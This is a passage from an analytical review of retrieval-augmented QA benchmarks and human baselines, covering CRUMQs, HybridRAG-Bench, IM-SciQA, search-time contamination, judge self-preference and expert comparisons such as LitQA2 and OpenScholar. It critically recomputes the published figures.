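1. A language model extracts topics from the collection and from requests that go with it.
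2. Software gathers up to 200 recent articles on each topic from sources such as Google News and PubMed, aiming for material newer than the models' training data.
3. A model writes questions from groups of two to six text chunks, at least one of which comes from the new articles.
4. The system searches the original collection for each question, and a model checks that the top ten results don't answer it.
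5. A model discards questions with the wrong number of hops, and those that fail checks such as whether the answer is correct and unique.

The original collection should therefore lack at least one fact that each question needs. Llama 3.3 70B wrote and checked the 3,048 questions.

To measure cheating, Liu and colleagues gave models all the necessary documents, including the new ones, and then ran the DiRe probe:

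cheatability = F1 on the probe / F1 with all the evidence

The ratio was as high as 96.7% on MultiHop-RAG, an earlier set of questions about news, but no higher than 23.6% on CRUMQs. The paper's headline figure is a reduction of up to 81.0%. The reduction between the two maximums is only 76%, so the 81.0% presumably comes from the model or task with the largest gap.

This is good evidence that CRUMQs are harder to cheat on, but not that their multi-hop structure is the reason. The models may have known some of the older news in MultiHop-RAG, and the probe counts answers from memory as cheating. The models also did poorly on CRUMQs when given all the evidence, scoring at most 31.9 F1, compared with 84.4 on MultiHop-RAG. The questions could be harder, but some could also be faulty, as Liu and colleagues checked only a subset by hand. F1 also penalises correct answers that are worded differently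 from the reference.

They also tested RAG systems on the original collection alone, where an ideal system would detect that evidence is missing. An LLM judged whether each response was acceptable, and a second check compared the response with the reference answer. The baseline was UAEval4RAG, an earlier method for generating unanswerable questions.

| Model | Acceptable, UAEval4RAG | Acceptable, CRUMQs | Matches reference, UAEval4RAG | Matches reference, CRUMQs |
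|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 23% | 39% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 28% | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 24% | 26% | 12% |

GPT-5 did equally badly on both sets, so CRUMQs aren't harder for every model. Declining to answer doesn't seem to be enough for a response to count as "acceptable." With a different search setup, GPT-4o left 80% of CRUMQs unanswered, but the judge accepted only 29% of its responses.

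The last column shows that the pipeline did not block memory completely. Between 12% and 19% of responses matched the reference even though the collection was supposed to lack a necessary fact. Liu and colleagues attribute these matches to parametric memory, although lucky guesses and mistakes in the fourth step could also contribute.

### HybridRAG-Bench

Lin and colleagues built HybridRAG-Bench from recent arXiv papers on reinforcement learning, governance and policy, and bioinformatics. Software turns the papers into a knowledge graph, a network that links things such as methods and datasets by the relations described in the text. It then picks a path through the graph, and a language model writes a question from that path and the passages that support it. Three people checked 300 of the 2,869 questions. They judged 96% of those 300 answerable and 92% of their reference answers correct.

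The questions are of six types. Single-hop questions follow one link, sometimes with a condition such as a year. Multi-hop questions follow at least two, and the difficult ones pass through items with many links, which makes it easier to follow the wrong one. Counterfactual questions change one fact and ask what would result. Open-ended questions ask for a short explanation.

The table gives the results for DeepSeek V3.2, the largest of the seven models tested, averaged here over all questions in the three fields. The EvoReasoner system searches both the graph and the text.

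| Question type | No documents | Plain RAG | EvoReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 33% | 49% | 77% |
| Single-hop with a condition | 38% | 69% | 82% |
| Multi-hop | 27% | 38% | 64% |
| Difficult multi-hop | 25% | 24% | 62% |
| Counterfactual | 82% | 14% | 68% |
| Open-ended | 59% | 71% | 91% |

With plain RAG, accuracy halves from single-hop to difficult multi-hop questions, and retrieval gives no benefit on the difficult ones. EvoReasoner loses only 15 points. It may have an advantage because the questions come from the same graph it searches. But GraphRAG and LightRAG, which build their own graphs from the text, also reached about 70% with DeepSeek on the reinforcement learning questions, compared with 76% for EvoReasoner.

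Surprisingly, DeepSeek does best on counterfactual questions with no documents and worst with plain RAG. The reference answers are deliberately cautious, so a sensible general answer may be enough to pass. When given passages that don't address the hypothetical, the model may reply that it doesn't know. Lin and colleagues saw such replies in a related setup that supplied only nearby facts from the graph.

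The counterfactual questions also distort the overall score. Plain RAG appears to add only about 4 points to DeepSeek's accuracy, from 40% to 45%, but it adds 14 points when these questions are excluded, from 35% to 49%.

With a plain prompt and no documents, the seven models that Lin and colleagues tested scored between 20% and 44% across the three fields, even though the researchers assume that the answers are newer than the models' training data and can't come from memory alone. A likely reason is that new papers repeat old facts. The LiveBrowseComp team guarded against this by having people look for older sources and discard any question those sources could answer.

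### When the search finds the answer key

A model with live web search may also find a benchmark question online with its answer, since benchmarks are often public. Researchers call this search-time contamination. Han and colleagues, who first named it in 2025, looked for visits to Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets. This method misses copies on other sites, and a visit doesn't prove that the model retrieved the answer.

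In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked separately for signs of the benchmark in search results, pages containing the question's text or source, and pages with both the question and its answer. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an Alibaba system, on six medical benchmarks. Its searches turned up the answers to 24% of the questions on MedMCQA, which is drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, and to between 1% and 8% on each of the other five.

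On MedMCQA questions where the system found a leaked answer, its accuracy rose from 19% just before it found the answer to 79% one step later. The 19% is artificially low because steps without any answer counted as wrong. Leaving these questions out lowers accuracy on the benchmark only from 87% to about 85%, because the system also got most of the other questions right.

The paper estimates that contamination inflated accuracy by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure appears to be the difference between 24.8% accuracy on all the questions and 20.8% on those with no sign of contamination. But the system found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can account for at most 2 points of the difference. The rest may reflect differences in difficulty.

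Leakage can be much higher in commercial systems. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a US medical exam benchmark. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaked answers could add little to its score. The same leak rate could make the score meaningless on a benchmark where the model scores poorly without search.

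### What a no-document test can rule out

If a model scores close to zero without documents, as on LiveBrowseComp, remembering or guessing whole answers cannot explain a good score with search.

The model could still remember some of the hops. LiveBrowseComp guarantees only one recent fact per question, so the others may be old. In the Hield example, the model might need the tournament passage to learn the MVP's name but recall the team from memory. Removing one gold passage at a time, as in the DiRe probe, would reveal this.

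A low score from a model that sees only the question doesn't rule out shortcuts. On HotpotQA, such a model scored 19.6 F1, so the documents clearly mattered, but a model that read a single passage scored 64.8.

A high score without documents is also ambiguous, because the model may have memorised the answers, worked them out from general knowledge, or given vague replies that the judge accepted.

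Subtracting the no-document score from the score with search doesn't reliably measure what retrieval adds, because models that search often miss questions they could have answered from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* describes an experiment in which six models searched a collection without the documents that supported the answers. On average, they got 6.2% of questions right in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they didn't search.

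Finally, a no-document test can't detect search-time contamination, because it turns the search off. To detect it, evaluators need a record of what the model searched for and read, but Wang and colleagues note that commercial systems usually provide only a summary and a list of links.

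## How do models compare with experts who read the same papers?

At a conference on language resources in May 2026, Lee and colleagues presented IM-SciQA, a set of 13,672 questions about pairs of biomedical papers, along with a human baseline. Given the right papers, two biomedical experts scored 97.5% and the best model, GPT-5, scored 90.0%. With papers from a search, GPT-5 scored 77.5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that recent models are fluent but worse than experts at factual consistency and multi-hop reasoning, and that the gap is widest under realistic retrieval.

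The experts beat every model when given the same evidence. The rest of the conclusion goes beyond what the experiment tested, because nobody checked the answers claim by claim and the experts never worked from search results.

### How the questions came about

Lee and colleagues started with 20,281 articles from 2019 to 2024 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. They kept the 8,211 that had full text, an abstract and references, and that cited at least three other papers in the archive. An automatic pipeline did most of the remaining work:

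1. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote simple questions about each paper, each with an answer and the sentence that supports it. Software threw out every item whose supporting sentence did not appear word for word in the paper.
2. Software compared the embeddings of these questions across papers. Comparing questions, not answers, finds papers that report the same kind of fact, such as the accuracy of a test, even when the facts differ. This gave 14,365 pairs, each with a "source" paper and a "target" paper.
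3. Software placed each target paper among 29 distractors, most of which shared keywords with the source paper. It then picked the fact in the target that least resembled anything in the distractors.
4. A more capable model turned that fact into a clue to the target paper, wrote a question that combines one fact from each paper, and merged the clue and the question. It rejected 693 pairs because the two facts had no meaningful connection, which left 13,672 questions.

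One clue from the paper is "Which paper measured the incidence of pneumonia among Japanese participants in 2023?" Suppose, using invented findings, that the target paper reports that a vaccine prevented 30% of pneumonia cases, and the source paper reports 20% for a different vaccine. The merged question would ask whether the vaccine in the paper on Japanese participants worked better than the one in the source paper. To reach the correct answer, which is yes, a reader has to identify the target paper, find the percentage in each paper and compare the two.

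This task is simpler than much of what researchers do with two papers. The model that wrote the final questions worked only from the papers' titles and a few question-and-answer pairs, so every answer has to follow from a couple of short facts.

Four graduate students rated 210 of the simple questions and gave 202 of them full marks. Most of the other eight had a supporting sentence that didn't fit the question, so Lee and colleagues removed the 10% of items that looked most likely to have this fault, leaving 411,409. Four annotators later rated 150 of the two-paper questions on whether they were well written, answerable, sensible as a combination and impossible to answer without both papers, and the ratings were mostly high. Lee and colleagues also checked by hand that every clue in the 300-question test set fits only one of its 30 candidate papers.

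The automatic check on the finished questions is less reassuring. The model wrote and graded each question in response to the same prompt, and no question failed. No one tested whether a model could still answer with one paper removed, as Trivedi and colleagues did with the DiRe probe. The annotators thought both papers were necessary, which is some evidence, but people are bad at guessing which shortcuts a model will find.

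### Results with the right papers

Lee and colleagues tested nine models, giving each the source paper and a second paper. In the gold-evidence condition, the second paper was the target paper. In the retrieved-evidence condition, it was the paper that the best search model had ranked first among 30 candidates, which was the right one for 67.3% of the test questions. GPT-5 compared each answer with the reference answer and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 point. The table shows the average points as percentages, along with F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer.

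| | Gold evidence | Retrieved evidence | Drop | F1, gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 97.5 | Not tested | – | 32.4 |
| GPT-5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 12.5 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 85.5 | 73.0 | 12.5 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 83.5 | 70.5 | 13.0 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.0 | 71.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.0 | 68.5 | 7.5 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.0 | 67.0 | 8.0 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.0 | 51.5 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
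| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.0 | 51.5 | 5.5 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26.5 | 26.0 | 0.5 | 33.7 |

The gold-evidence scores come from only 100 questions, so chance could account for part of the experts' lead. The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval gives the experts an upper limit above 100%, which is impossible. Wilson's formula behaves better near the ends of the scale. For a score p on n questions, with z = 1.96, the limits are

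(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives about 92% to 99% for the experts and 83% to 94% for GPT-5. The intervals overlap slightly, but a similar calculation for the difference puts the experts' lead at about 1 to 15 points. The lead is probably real, though it could be very small. Both calculations treat each answer as either right or wrong and the two sets of answers as independent. Accounting for half marks, and for experts and models presumably having answered the same 100 questions, would probably narrow the range a little.

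None of this accounts for the choice of experts. Two other biomedical researchers might have done noticeably worse. Lee and colleagues also don't report how much time these two had, what they could look up, or whether each answered all 100 questions.

When discussing the gold-evidence scores, Lee and colleagues call the leading models near human level, but in the conclusion they call recent models inferior to experts. Both descriptions fit the gap of 7.5 points on 100 questions, so it is better to quote the number.

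### GPT-5 as judge and contestant

GPT-5 graded everyone's answers, including its own, and there is some evidence that judge models favour their own answers in this kind of task. In the medical evaluation reported in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge model ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were probably responding to something in the text.

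Writing style may explain why model judges favour their own output. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool, so there was no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. It returned when the selections were labelled, with judges giving higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as someone else's, whether or not the labels were true.

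IM-SciQA answers are ordinary prose, so GPT-5, as the judge, may well have favored its own, though grading against a reference answer leaves less room for preference. If it did favor its own answers, the experts' real lead over it is larger than 7.5 points, so the main result still holds. GPT-5's 4.5-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 is more doubtful, because this bias could have inflated it and the difference is too small to trust on 100 questions.

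A second judge would help, but according to *Play Favorites* (2025), human scores are needed to tell whether a judge prefers its own answers because they are better. Here, people would need to regrade 100 answers from each of the top few models, which might take a few days.

The reference answers may also give GPT-5 an advantage. Lee and colleagues say only that they used high-capacity language models to write them, without naming any. If a model related to GPT-5 wrote them, GPT-5 would tend to include the same details and phrase them the same way.

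### Fluency, consistency and reasoning

Lee and colleagues infer from two kinds of score that small models tend to write plausible answers with the facts wrong. GPT-5's judged accuracy is 3.4 times that of Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, but its F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, is only 1.5 times as high. The inference is reasonable for Gemma 3 1B, whose answers shared many words with the references but had a judged accuracy of only 26.5%.

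The judge didn't see the two papers, so its scores measured only correctness and don't establish a gap in factual consistency between experts and the best models. GPT-5 could have added a claim that appears in neither paper and still received full marks, or lost half a mark for leaving out a detail even though the papers supported everything it wrote. The experts' answers could also contain unsupported claims.

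Nobody rated the answers' fluency either, and word overlap is a poor substitute for such ratings. The experts' word-overlap F1 was 32.4, slightly below Gemma 3 1B's 33.7, although their accuracy was nearly four times as high. The experts also scored below a small model on BERTScore, which compares word embeddings and so gives some credit for paraphrase. They scored 44.7, and Gemma 3 4B scored 46.5.

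Answer length is a likely reason. The reference answers average about 45 words. If an expert writes nine words, all of them in the reference, precision is 1 but recall is 9/45, or 0.2, and F1 is about 33 out of 100. A model can easily score higher by repeating the question in full sentences, even if it gets the comparison backwards. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of only 15.0 despite an accuracy of 82.0%, perhaps because its answers were very long.

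The evidence on multi-hop reasoning is better, but still indirect. With gold evidence, nobody has to search for the target paper, so the task is to find a fact in each paper and combine them. GPT-5 could have lost its ten points by misreading a number, giving half an answer or combining two correct facts wrongly, but Lee and colleagues didn't sort the errors. Few of the reference answers can be wrong, because two experts working from the papers could hardly have matched 97.5% of them otherwise. Most of the points GPT-5 lost therefore probably came from its own errors or the judge's.

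### The experts never used the search

With the same evidence, experts scored 97.5% and GPT-5 scored 90%, a gap of 7.5 points. GPT-5's score fell to 77.5% when a separate embedding model chose the target paper. This widened the gap to 20 points, the largest in the experiment, but that figure compares experts who had the right paper with a model that often didn't. Nobody knows how many points the experts would have lost with the retrieved papers.

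A rough range is easy to calculate. A contestant who scores a with the right paper and b with a wrong one should get

score = 0.673 × a + 0.327 × b

If a is 97.5%, experts who refused to answer whenever they had the wrong paper would score 66%, well below GPT-5. Refusing would be sensible, but this scoring gives no credit for it. Experts who could run their own searches would probably do much better, because someone looking for Japanese participants will notice that a paper has none and open another. Their score could approach 97.5% again. So under equal conditions the experts might be 12 points behind GPT-5 or 20 points ahead, depending largely on whether those conditions let them search.

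The same mismatch appears in *M3SciQA* (Li, Shangguan and colleagues, 2024), from which Lee and colleagues took their scoring method. *M3SciQA* has 1,452 questions about natural language processing papers. In each question, a figure or table in one paper points to a cited paper that contains the answer. Experts scored 76.5% when they knew which cited paper to read. The best model, Command R+, scored 33.25% using papers that GPT-4o had ranked.

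Li and colleagues acknowledge the difference in a footnote. They also tested how well the experts could find the cited paper, using mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right paper comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, then averages the points. Experts scored 0.796 and GPT-4o about 0.5. The experts' score means that they put the right paper first between 59% and 80% of the time. If they had then answered from their first choice, and scored nothing whenever it was wrong, their 76.5% would have fallen to between 45% and 61%. Their lead over the models of early 2024 would have shrunk from 43 points to between 12 and 28.

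### GPT-5 without the right paper

In IM-SciQA, GPT-5's score fell by only 12.5 points even though the search returned the wrong paper for about a third of the questions.

The search found the right paper for 202 of the 300 test questions and missed it for 98. GPT-5 scored 77.5% overall, or 232.5 points out of 300. If it scored 90% on the 202 questions, as it did when given gold evidence, it earned 181.8 points on them. The other 50.7 points would have come from the 98 questions for which it had the wrong paper, a score of about 52% on those questions.

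This estimate assumes that the retrieved-evidence score covers all 300 questions, that the 100 gold-evidence questions are typical of them, and that questions with successful searches are no easier than the others. Sampling error alone could move the estimate by about 19 points either way. But even if GPT-5 had answered all 202 perfectly, it would have needed 30.5 points from the other 98, so it scored at least 31% on those without a paper that the question supposedly required.

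Half marks might explain much of this. In the vaccine example, a model with only the source paper can report that that paper's vaccine prevented 20% of cases. If GPT-5 as judge gave every such answer half a point, the average would be 50% even without memory or guessing. But GPT-5 may also have guessed, since a question about which of two vaccines worked better has few possible answers, and the wording may hint at the right one. It may have remembered the target paper, because papers made freely available between 2019 and 2024 are likely to be in its training data. In other cases, the wrong paper may have contained a similar fact, since the distractors tend to cover related subjects.

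Lee and colleagues interpret the small drop as partial robustness, meaning that a model can reason from the source paper even when the other paper is wrong. But if that reasoning often leads to the full reference answer, the question didn't need two papers. Running the models with only the source paper, and again with no papers, would help distinguish these explanations. Lee and colleagues report neither run, so it's hard to know how much of GPT-5's 90% with gold evidence reflects combining the papers.

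The "realistic" condition also made retrieval quite easy. The search used only the clue as its query, not the longer merged question, and chose from 30 candidates. A search over the full collection found the right paper 24.0% of the time. At that rate, GPT-5 would score about 61%, assuming it still scored 90% with the right paper and 52% with a wrong one.

However, the 24.0% probably understates the search's performance, because a clue only has to be unique among its own 30 candidates. When Lee and colleagues replaced the related distractors with random papers, the search found the target for just 73.7% of questions, and many of the supposedly wrong choices contained information that could count as a valid answer. More clues will fit several papers when the search covers the whole collection.

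### Do stronger models depend more on the evidence?

GPT-5 lost 12.5 points when the search chose the paper, and Gemma 3 1B lost half a point. Lee and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more heavily on having exactly the right evidence. The calculation for GPT-5 can be repeated for the other models, under the same assumptions:

| Model | With the right paper | With a wrong paper (estimated) |
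|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 48% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27% | 25% |

With a wrong paper, GPT-5 does about as well as Qwen3 and Gemma 3 27B, and better than the small models. It loses more points when a wrong paper replaces the right one, mainly because it gains more from the right paper. The right paper barely helps Gemma 3 1B, so that model has almost no gain to lose.

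As a share of the gold-evidence score, GPT-5 drops 14%, Claude Opus 4.1 drops 15% and Gemma 3 4B drops 13%. Some mid-range models drop about 10%, so stronger models may be slightly more sensitive, but the data can't show this because GPT-5's 12.5-point drop has a margin of error of about 8 points. GPT-5 does rely more on the evidence in one sense, since its answers change more when the evidence changes, but a model should respond to evidence this way, and that is different from being fragile.

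### The citation-based version

CIM-SciQA is a smaller set of 74 questions in which the source paper cites the target paper. Lee and colleagues built it from 51 papers whose cited papers were all in their collection. They looked for sentences with a single citation, so that each pointed to exactly one other paper. The model had to find the right citation in the source paper and then answer from the full text of both papers.

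GPT-5 scored 92.6%, gpt-oss-20b 85.1% and Gemma 3 1B 44.6%. Lee and colleagues left out Claude Opus 4.1 and the experts for budget reasons. GPT-5's score is higher than its 90.0% with gold evidence on the main set, but with 74 questions the confidence interval runs from about 84% to 97%, so the difference is within the margin of error.

Lee and colleagues think that the citation questions are easier, and Gemma 3 1B's score supports this. It got 26.5% on the main set with the right paper provided, so better searching can't explain an 18-point improvement. GPT-5's score hardly dropped even though the models had to find the target paper themselves, but this doesn't show that citations solve the search problem, because Lee and colleagues don't report how often the models found the right citation. Without an expert score, there's no way to tell whether 92.6% is close to the human level on these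 questions or well below it.

### Newer models

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both date from August 2025, and no later model appears to have a published score on IM-SciQA. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tests a newer model, Claude Fable 5, along with two earlier Claude models and GPT-5, on eight other biomedical benchmarks. These include medical exams, rare-disease diagnosis, medical images and PubMedQA, whose questions each concern a single research abstract. None of them tests whether a model can combine information from two papers, so even a large improvement on them would not show that the gap on IM-SciQA has closed.

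The experts' score leaves little room to measure further progress with gold evidence. Even if a newer model answered all 100 questions correctly, its lead over the experts could still be due to chance. Researchers would need nearly 600 answers each from the model and the experts to have a good chance of telling 97.5% from 99.5%. IM-SciQA has enough questions for that, but the experts would have to answer several hundred more.

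## What do other human baselines measure?

On IM-SciQA, two experts with the right papers scored 97.5%. On BrowseComp, people searching the web under a time limit solved about 30% of the questions they tried. The difference comes more from the tests than from the people. "Human performance" can mean several things, so a model can score above one human baseline and below another on the same questions.

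In early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 answered 92.5% of the questions correctly on PubHealthBench, a multiple-choice test about British public health guidance. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people making quick web searches scored lower, at 88%. After experts checked a sample of the questions for faults, the team estimated that a perfect test taker would score about 97%, which is higher than GPT-4.5's score.

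A human baseline is usually one of four things:

- A ceiling is the best score that the questions allow, given that some of them are faulty. People estimate it by checking questions carefully, with the sources and reference answers in front of them.
- A score under set conditions is what a particular group of people get with certain documents, tools and time. The 88% is one of these, and so is the IM-SciQA experts' score.
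- Expert-written answers are answers that experts compose themselves, for someone to compare with the model's.
- Expert grading is experts' judgment of finished answers. The graders may never have tried the questions.

### Two minutes with a search engine

The UK Health Security Agency built PubHealthBench from 687 government guidance documents. Llama 3.3 70B wrote each question from a single passage, so the questions are not multi-hop. Each question has one right option and six wrong ones.

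Five of the agency's employees, none of them a trained public health specialist, answered 600 questions between them. They could use search engines but not AI tools, and their instructions recommended averaging no more than two minutes per question. Harris and colleagues wanted to imitate a member of the public looking something up, so the 88% does not estimate how well public health experts would do.

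The ceiling came from a separate review of 800 questions, which found about 5.5% of them ambiguous or invalid. Most of these had two equally good answers. A perfect test taker would guess right on about half of the faulty questions, so the ceiling is 100% − 5.5%/2, or roughly 97%.

GPT-4.5 answered without documents. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models with passages retrieved from the guidance, and ten of them scored above 88%. The exception was the tiny Gemma 3 1B, with 66.4%. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, with 99.5%, but it had written the questions. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, was next with 99.2%.

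Nine of the models also beat the supposed ceiling of 97%, which applied to test takers who didn't have the passage a question came from. The models probably beat it because the search usually found that passage. If two options are equally good, a model that can see the passage can pick the one that repeats its wording.

The people and the models with retrieval also had different tasks. The people had two minutes and could search the whole web. The models received passages from a collection of 5,358 that always included the right one, and the best search method ranked it in the top five for 97% of questions. If the agency's staff had received the same five passages, they would surely have scored above 88%.

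Multiple-choice tests also don't show what a model would write on its own. Feldman and colleagues had the models answer 760 questions without options, and an LLM judge checked whether each answer added anything that the guidance did not contain. The best model passed 64% of the time. The true share of consistent answers is probably higher, because the judge was given only the passage behind each question and failed answers for claims that other retrieved passages supported. No people answered the questions without options, so there is no human score to compare with the 64%.

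### Questions that people had already failed

Some human scores are low because the test makers excluded questions that people found easy. For BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions, the writers made sure that another person could not answer each question within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research also failed, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025).

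Screening questions against both people and models becomes less even-handed as models improve. Newer models can answer many questions that the screening models could not, while people search about as well as before. So when GPT 5.4 scored 72.1% in the LiveBrowseComp team's 2026 tests, it was being compared with people on questions chosen partly because people are slow at them. It may also have memorized some of the answers, as other models from 2026 had.

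Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) screened the questions in *LongBench v2* in a similar way and published enough detail to estimate the effect. The test has 503 four-option questions about documents such as research papers, novels, financial reports and computer code. The team hired 97 question writers who had, or were studying for, a degree at a top university. They chose 24 of these writers as reviewers, who also set the human baseline. Bai and colleagues call the reviewers experts, but told the question writers to avoid anything that needed much specialist knowledge.

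Reviewers earned 25 yuan (about $3.50) per question, could search for words within the files, and could answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes. They scored 53.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model tested, scored 57.7%.

If a reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, the question went back to its writer to be made harder, so the quickest correct answers never entered the human score. This happened to 7% of the submissions that reached a reviewer. Reviewers rejected another 8% for other faults and accepted the remaining 85%. Putting the easy 7% back, and counting all of them as correct, gives

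(0.85 × 53.7% + 0.07 × 100%) / 0.92 ≈ 57%

That is level with o1-preview, although o1-preview would presumably have gained from the easy questions too. Reviewers gave up on 8% of the questions, and crediting them with a random guess on each would add another two points to their score. In any case, with 503 questions, the margin of error on a four-point lead is about six points, so the result doesn't show that either side was better.

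It also can't show how well people understand long documents, because the participants had no time to read them. The median length is 54,000 words, which would take about three and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute.

The reviewers scored only 36% on the 125 questions that draw on several documents, which are the closest to multi-hop questions. On the 50 about academic papers and textbooks, they scored 22%, slightly worse than random guessing. Their median time on these was about six minutes. Reviewers who wanted to move on before the 15 minutes were up had to pick an option, and their pay didn't depend on picking the right one, so many of these answers were probably guesses.

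GPT-4o scored 44.0% on questions about several documents, where the reviewers scored 36%, and 48.6% on questions about one document, where the reviewers scored 55%. The IM-SciQA experts combined two papers almost perfectly, so the reviewers' low score on several documents is better explained by time and effort than by ability. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o is better than people at combining documents.

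### Biologists with a week to search

Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, gave people much more generous conditions. Their test, LitQA2, has 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent biology papers. Each answer should appear in the body of one paper but not in its abstract, so most of the work is finding that paper, and few questions should need facts from two papers.

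The nine participants all had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science. They had up to a week for each quiz and could use any online tools and the journals their institutions subscribed to. The team asked them not to use AI but couldn't enforce this. Participants earned $3 to $12 per question, or $50 to $100 an hour by their own estimates of the time they spent.

The opposing system, PaperQA2, is a RAG agent that can revise its searches and follow citations from one paper to another. It used about 14 papers per question. Both sides could decline to answer. The table's shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published accuracy and precision.

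| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 68% | 24% | 8% | 73.8% |
| PaperQA2 | 66% | 12% | 22% | 85.2% |

Skarlinski and colleagues conclude that PaperQA2 had superhuman precision (the last column) and about the same accuracy as people. Both conclusions fit the data, because PaperQA2 gave as many correct answers as the biologists and half as many wrong ones.

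But the biologists and PaperQA2 had different reasons to decline to answer. The biologists received a base payment for every question and a bonus for each correct answer, with no penalty for a wrong one, so they had an incentive to guess. PaperQA2 was told to say that it could not answer if the evidence was insufficient. Suppose the biologists had declined as often as PaperQA2 did by withholding their least certain answers, and that a quarter of the withheld answers were correct. Their accuracy would have fallen to about 64%, and their precision would have risen to about 83%. Most of PaperQA2's lead over the biologists could therefore come from the payment scheme.

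The experiment also had an unusual case of search-time contamination, which inflated people's scores instead of a model's. In a third round of quizzes, some people scored above 90% on questions that others had averaged 66% on. The team found that websites had copied part of the test from GitHub, so a Google search returned the answers. They dropped the affected human answers. PaperQA2's score didn't change because it doesn't use Google.

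In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, LitQA2 is the only one of several biology tests on which the models tested did not score below the experts. The models used PaperQA2 to search a collection that included all the papers the questions came from, while the biologists had to find those papers in the entire published literature. The models therefore had a much easier search for the same questions.

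The successor, LitQA3, has 168 questions with no options to choose from, so guessing is much harder. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) found that web search and other tools substantially raised leading models' scores on these questions. Its main results compare models with one another and with results on the older tests, but not with people. The 2024 human score can't serve as a baseline for LitQA3 because most of the questions are new and their format has changed. Across the whole benchmark, models scored 26 to 46 points lower than on comparable tasks in the original version, and nobody knows how much lower people would score.

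### Answers that experts write and grade

Many research questions, such as a request to survey recent work on a method, have no single correct answer. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) collected 108 of these in computer science, physics and biomedicine. PhD students and scientists with more than three years of research experience wrote the questions and answers, using ordinary search engines and no language models. They spent an average of 56 minutes on each question and its answer.

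OpenScholar is a RAG system that searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer, criticizes the draft and searches again if something is missing. Sixteen scientists compared its answers with the expert-written ones. The table also gives citation F1, calculated automatically on the same 108 questions. This score combines the share of statements that their citations support with the share of citations that are relevant.

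| System | Preferred to the expert's answer | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 32% | 0.7 |
| OpenScholar with its own 8B model | 51% | 42.8 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 37.5 |

The scientists' preference for an answer does not measure its factual consistency. The version of OpenScholar they liked best had less accurate citations than the smaller version. They also preferred the answers of GPT-4o alone about a third of the time, even though it had almost no valid citations.

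Length may explain part of the preference. The experts' answers averaged 424 words, while those of the two OpenScholar systems averaged 706 and 1,447, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. Asai and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to breadth and depth, which are valuable in a literature review. But an expert who spends an hour on 424 words could have written more, and nobody knows how the comparison would turn out with the same word limit for both sides.

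The sample is also small. If each question counts as one comparison, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 60% for the smaller system and from 61% to 78% for the larger one. The smaller system may be slightly better or worse than the experts, while the larger one's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced the paper's acceptance by a leading journal, but the models tested date from 2024.

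Graders can also check claims one at a time. Skarlinski and colleagues did this with WikiCrow, a system that uses PaperQA2 to write encyclopedia articles about human genes. They took statements from its articles and from Wikipedia's articles on the same genes, put them in the same format and shuffled them. Four researchers, paid at least $10 per statement, then graded 375 of the statements without knowing where each came from.

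Graders judged whether the cited sources supported each statement, regardless of other evidence. The sources supported 86.1% of WikiCrow's cited statements and 71.2% of Wikipedia's. WikiCrow left 3.5% of its statements uncited, compared with 13.6% for Wikipedia.

This directly compares the model with humans on something very close to factual consistency, and the model did better. However, the humans were Wikipedia's volunteer editors, who often aren't experts on the gene in question and weren't writing for a test. The grades are also somewhat uncertain, since the graders disagreed on 9 of the 40 statements that more than one of them saw.

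Expert graders can disagree even more about consistency in free answers. Feldman and colleagues had two experts grade the same 100 answers on whether the parts based on the guidance were accurate. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

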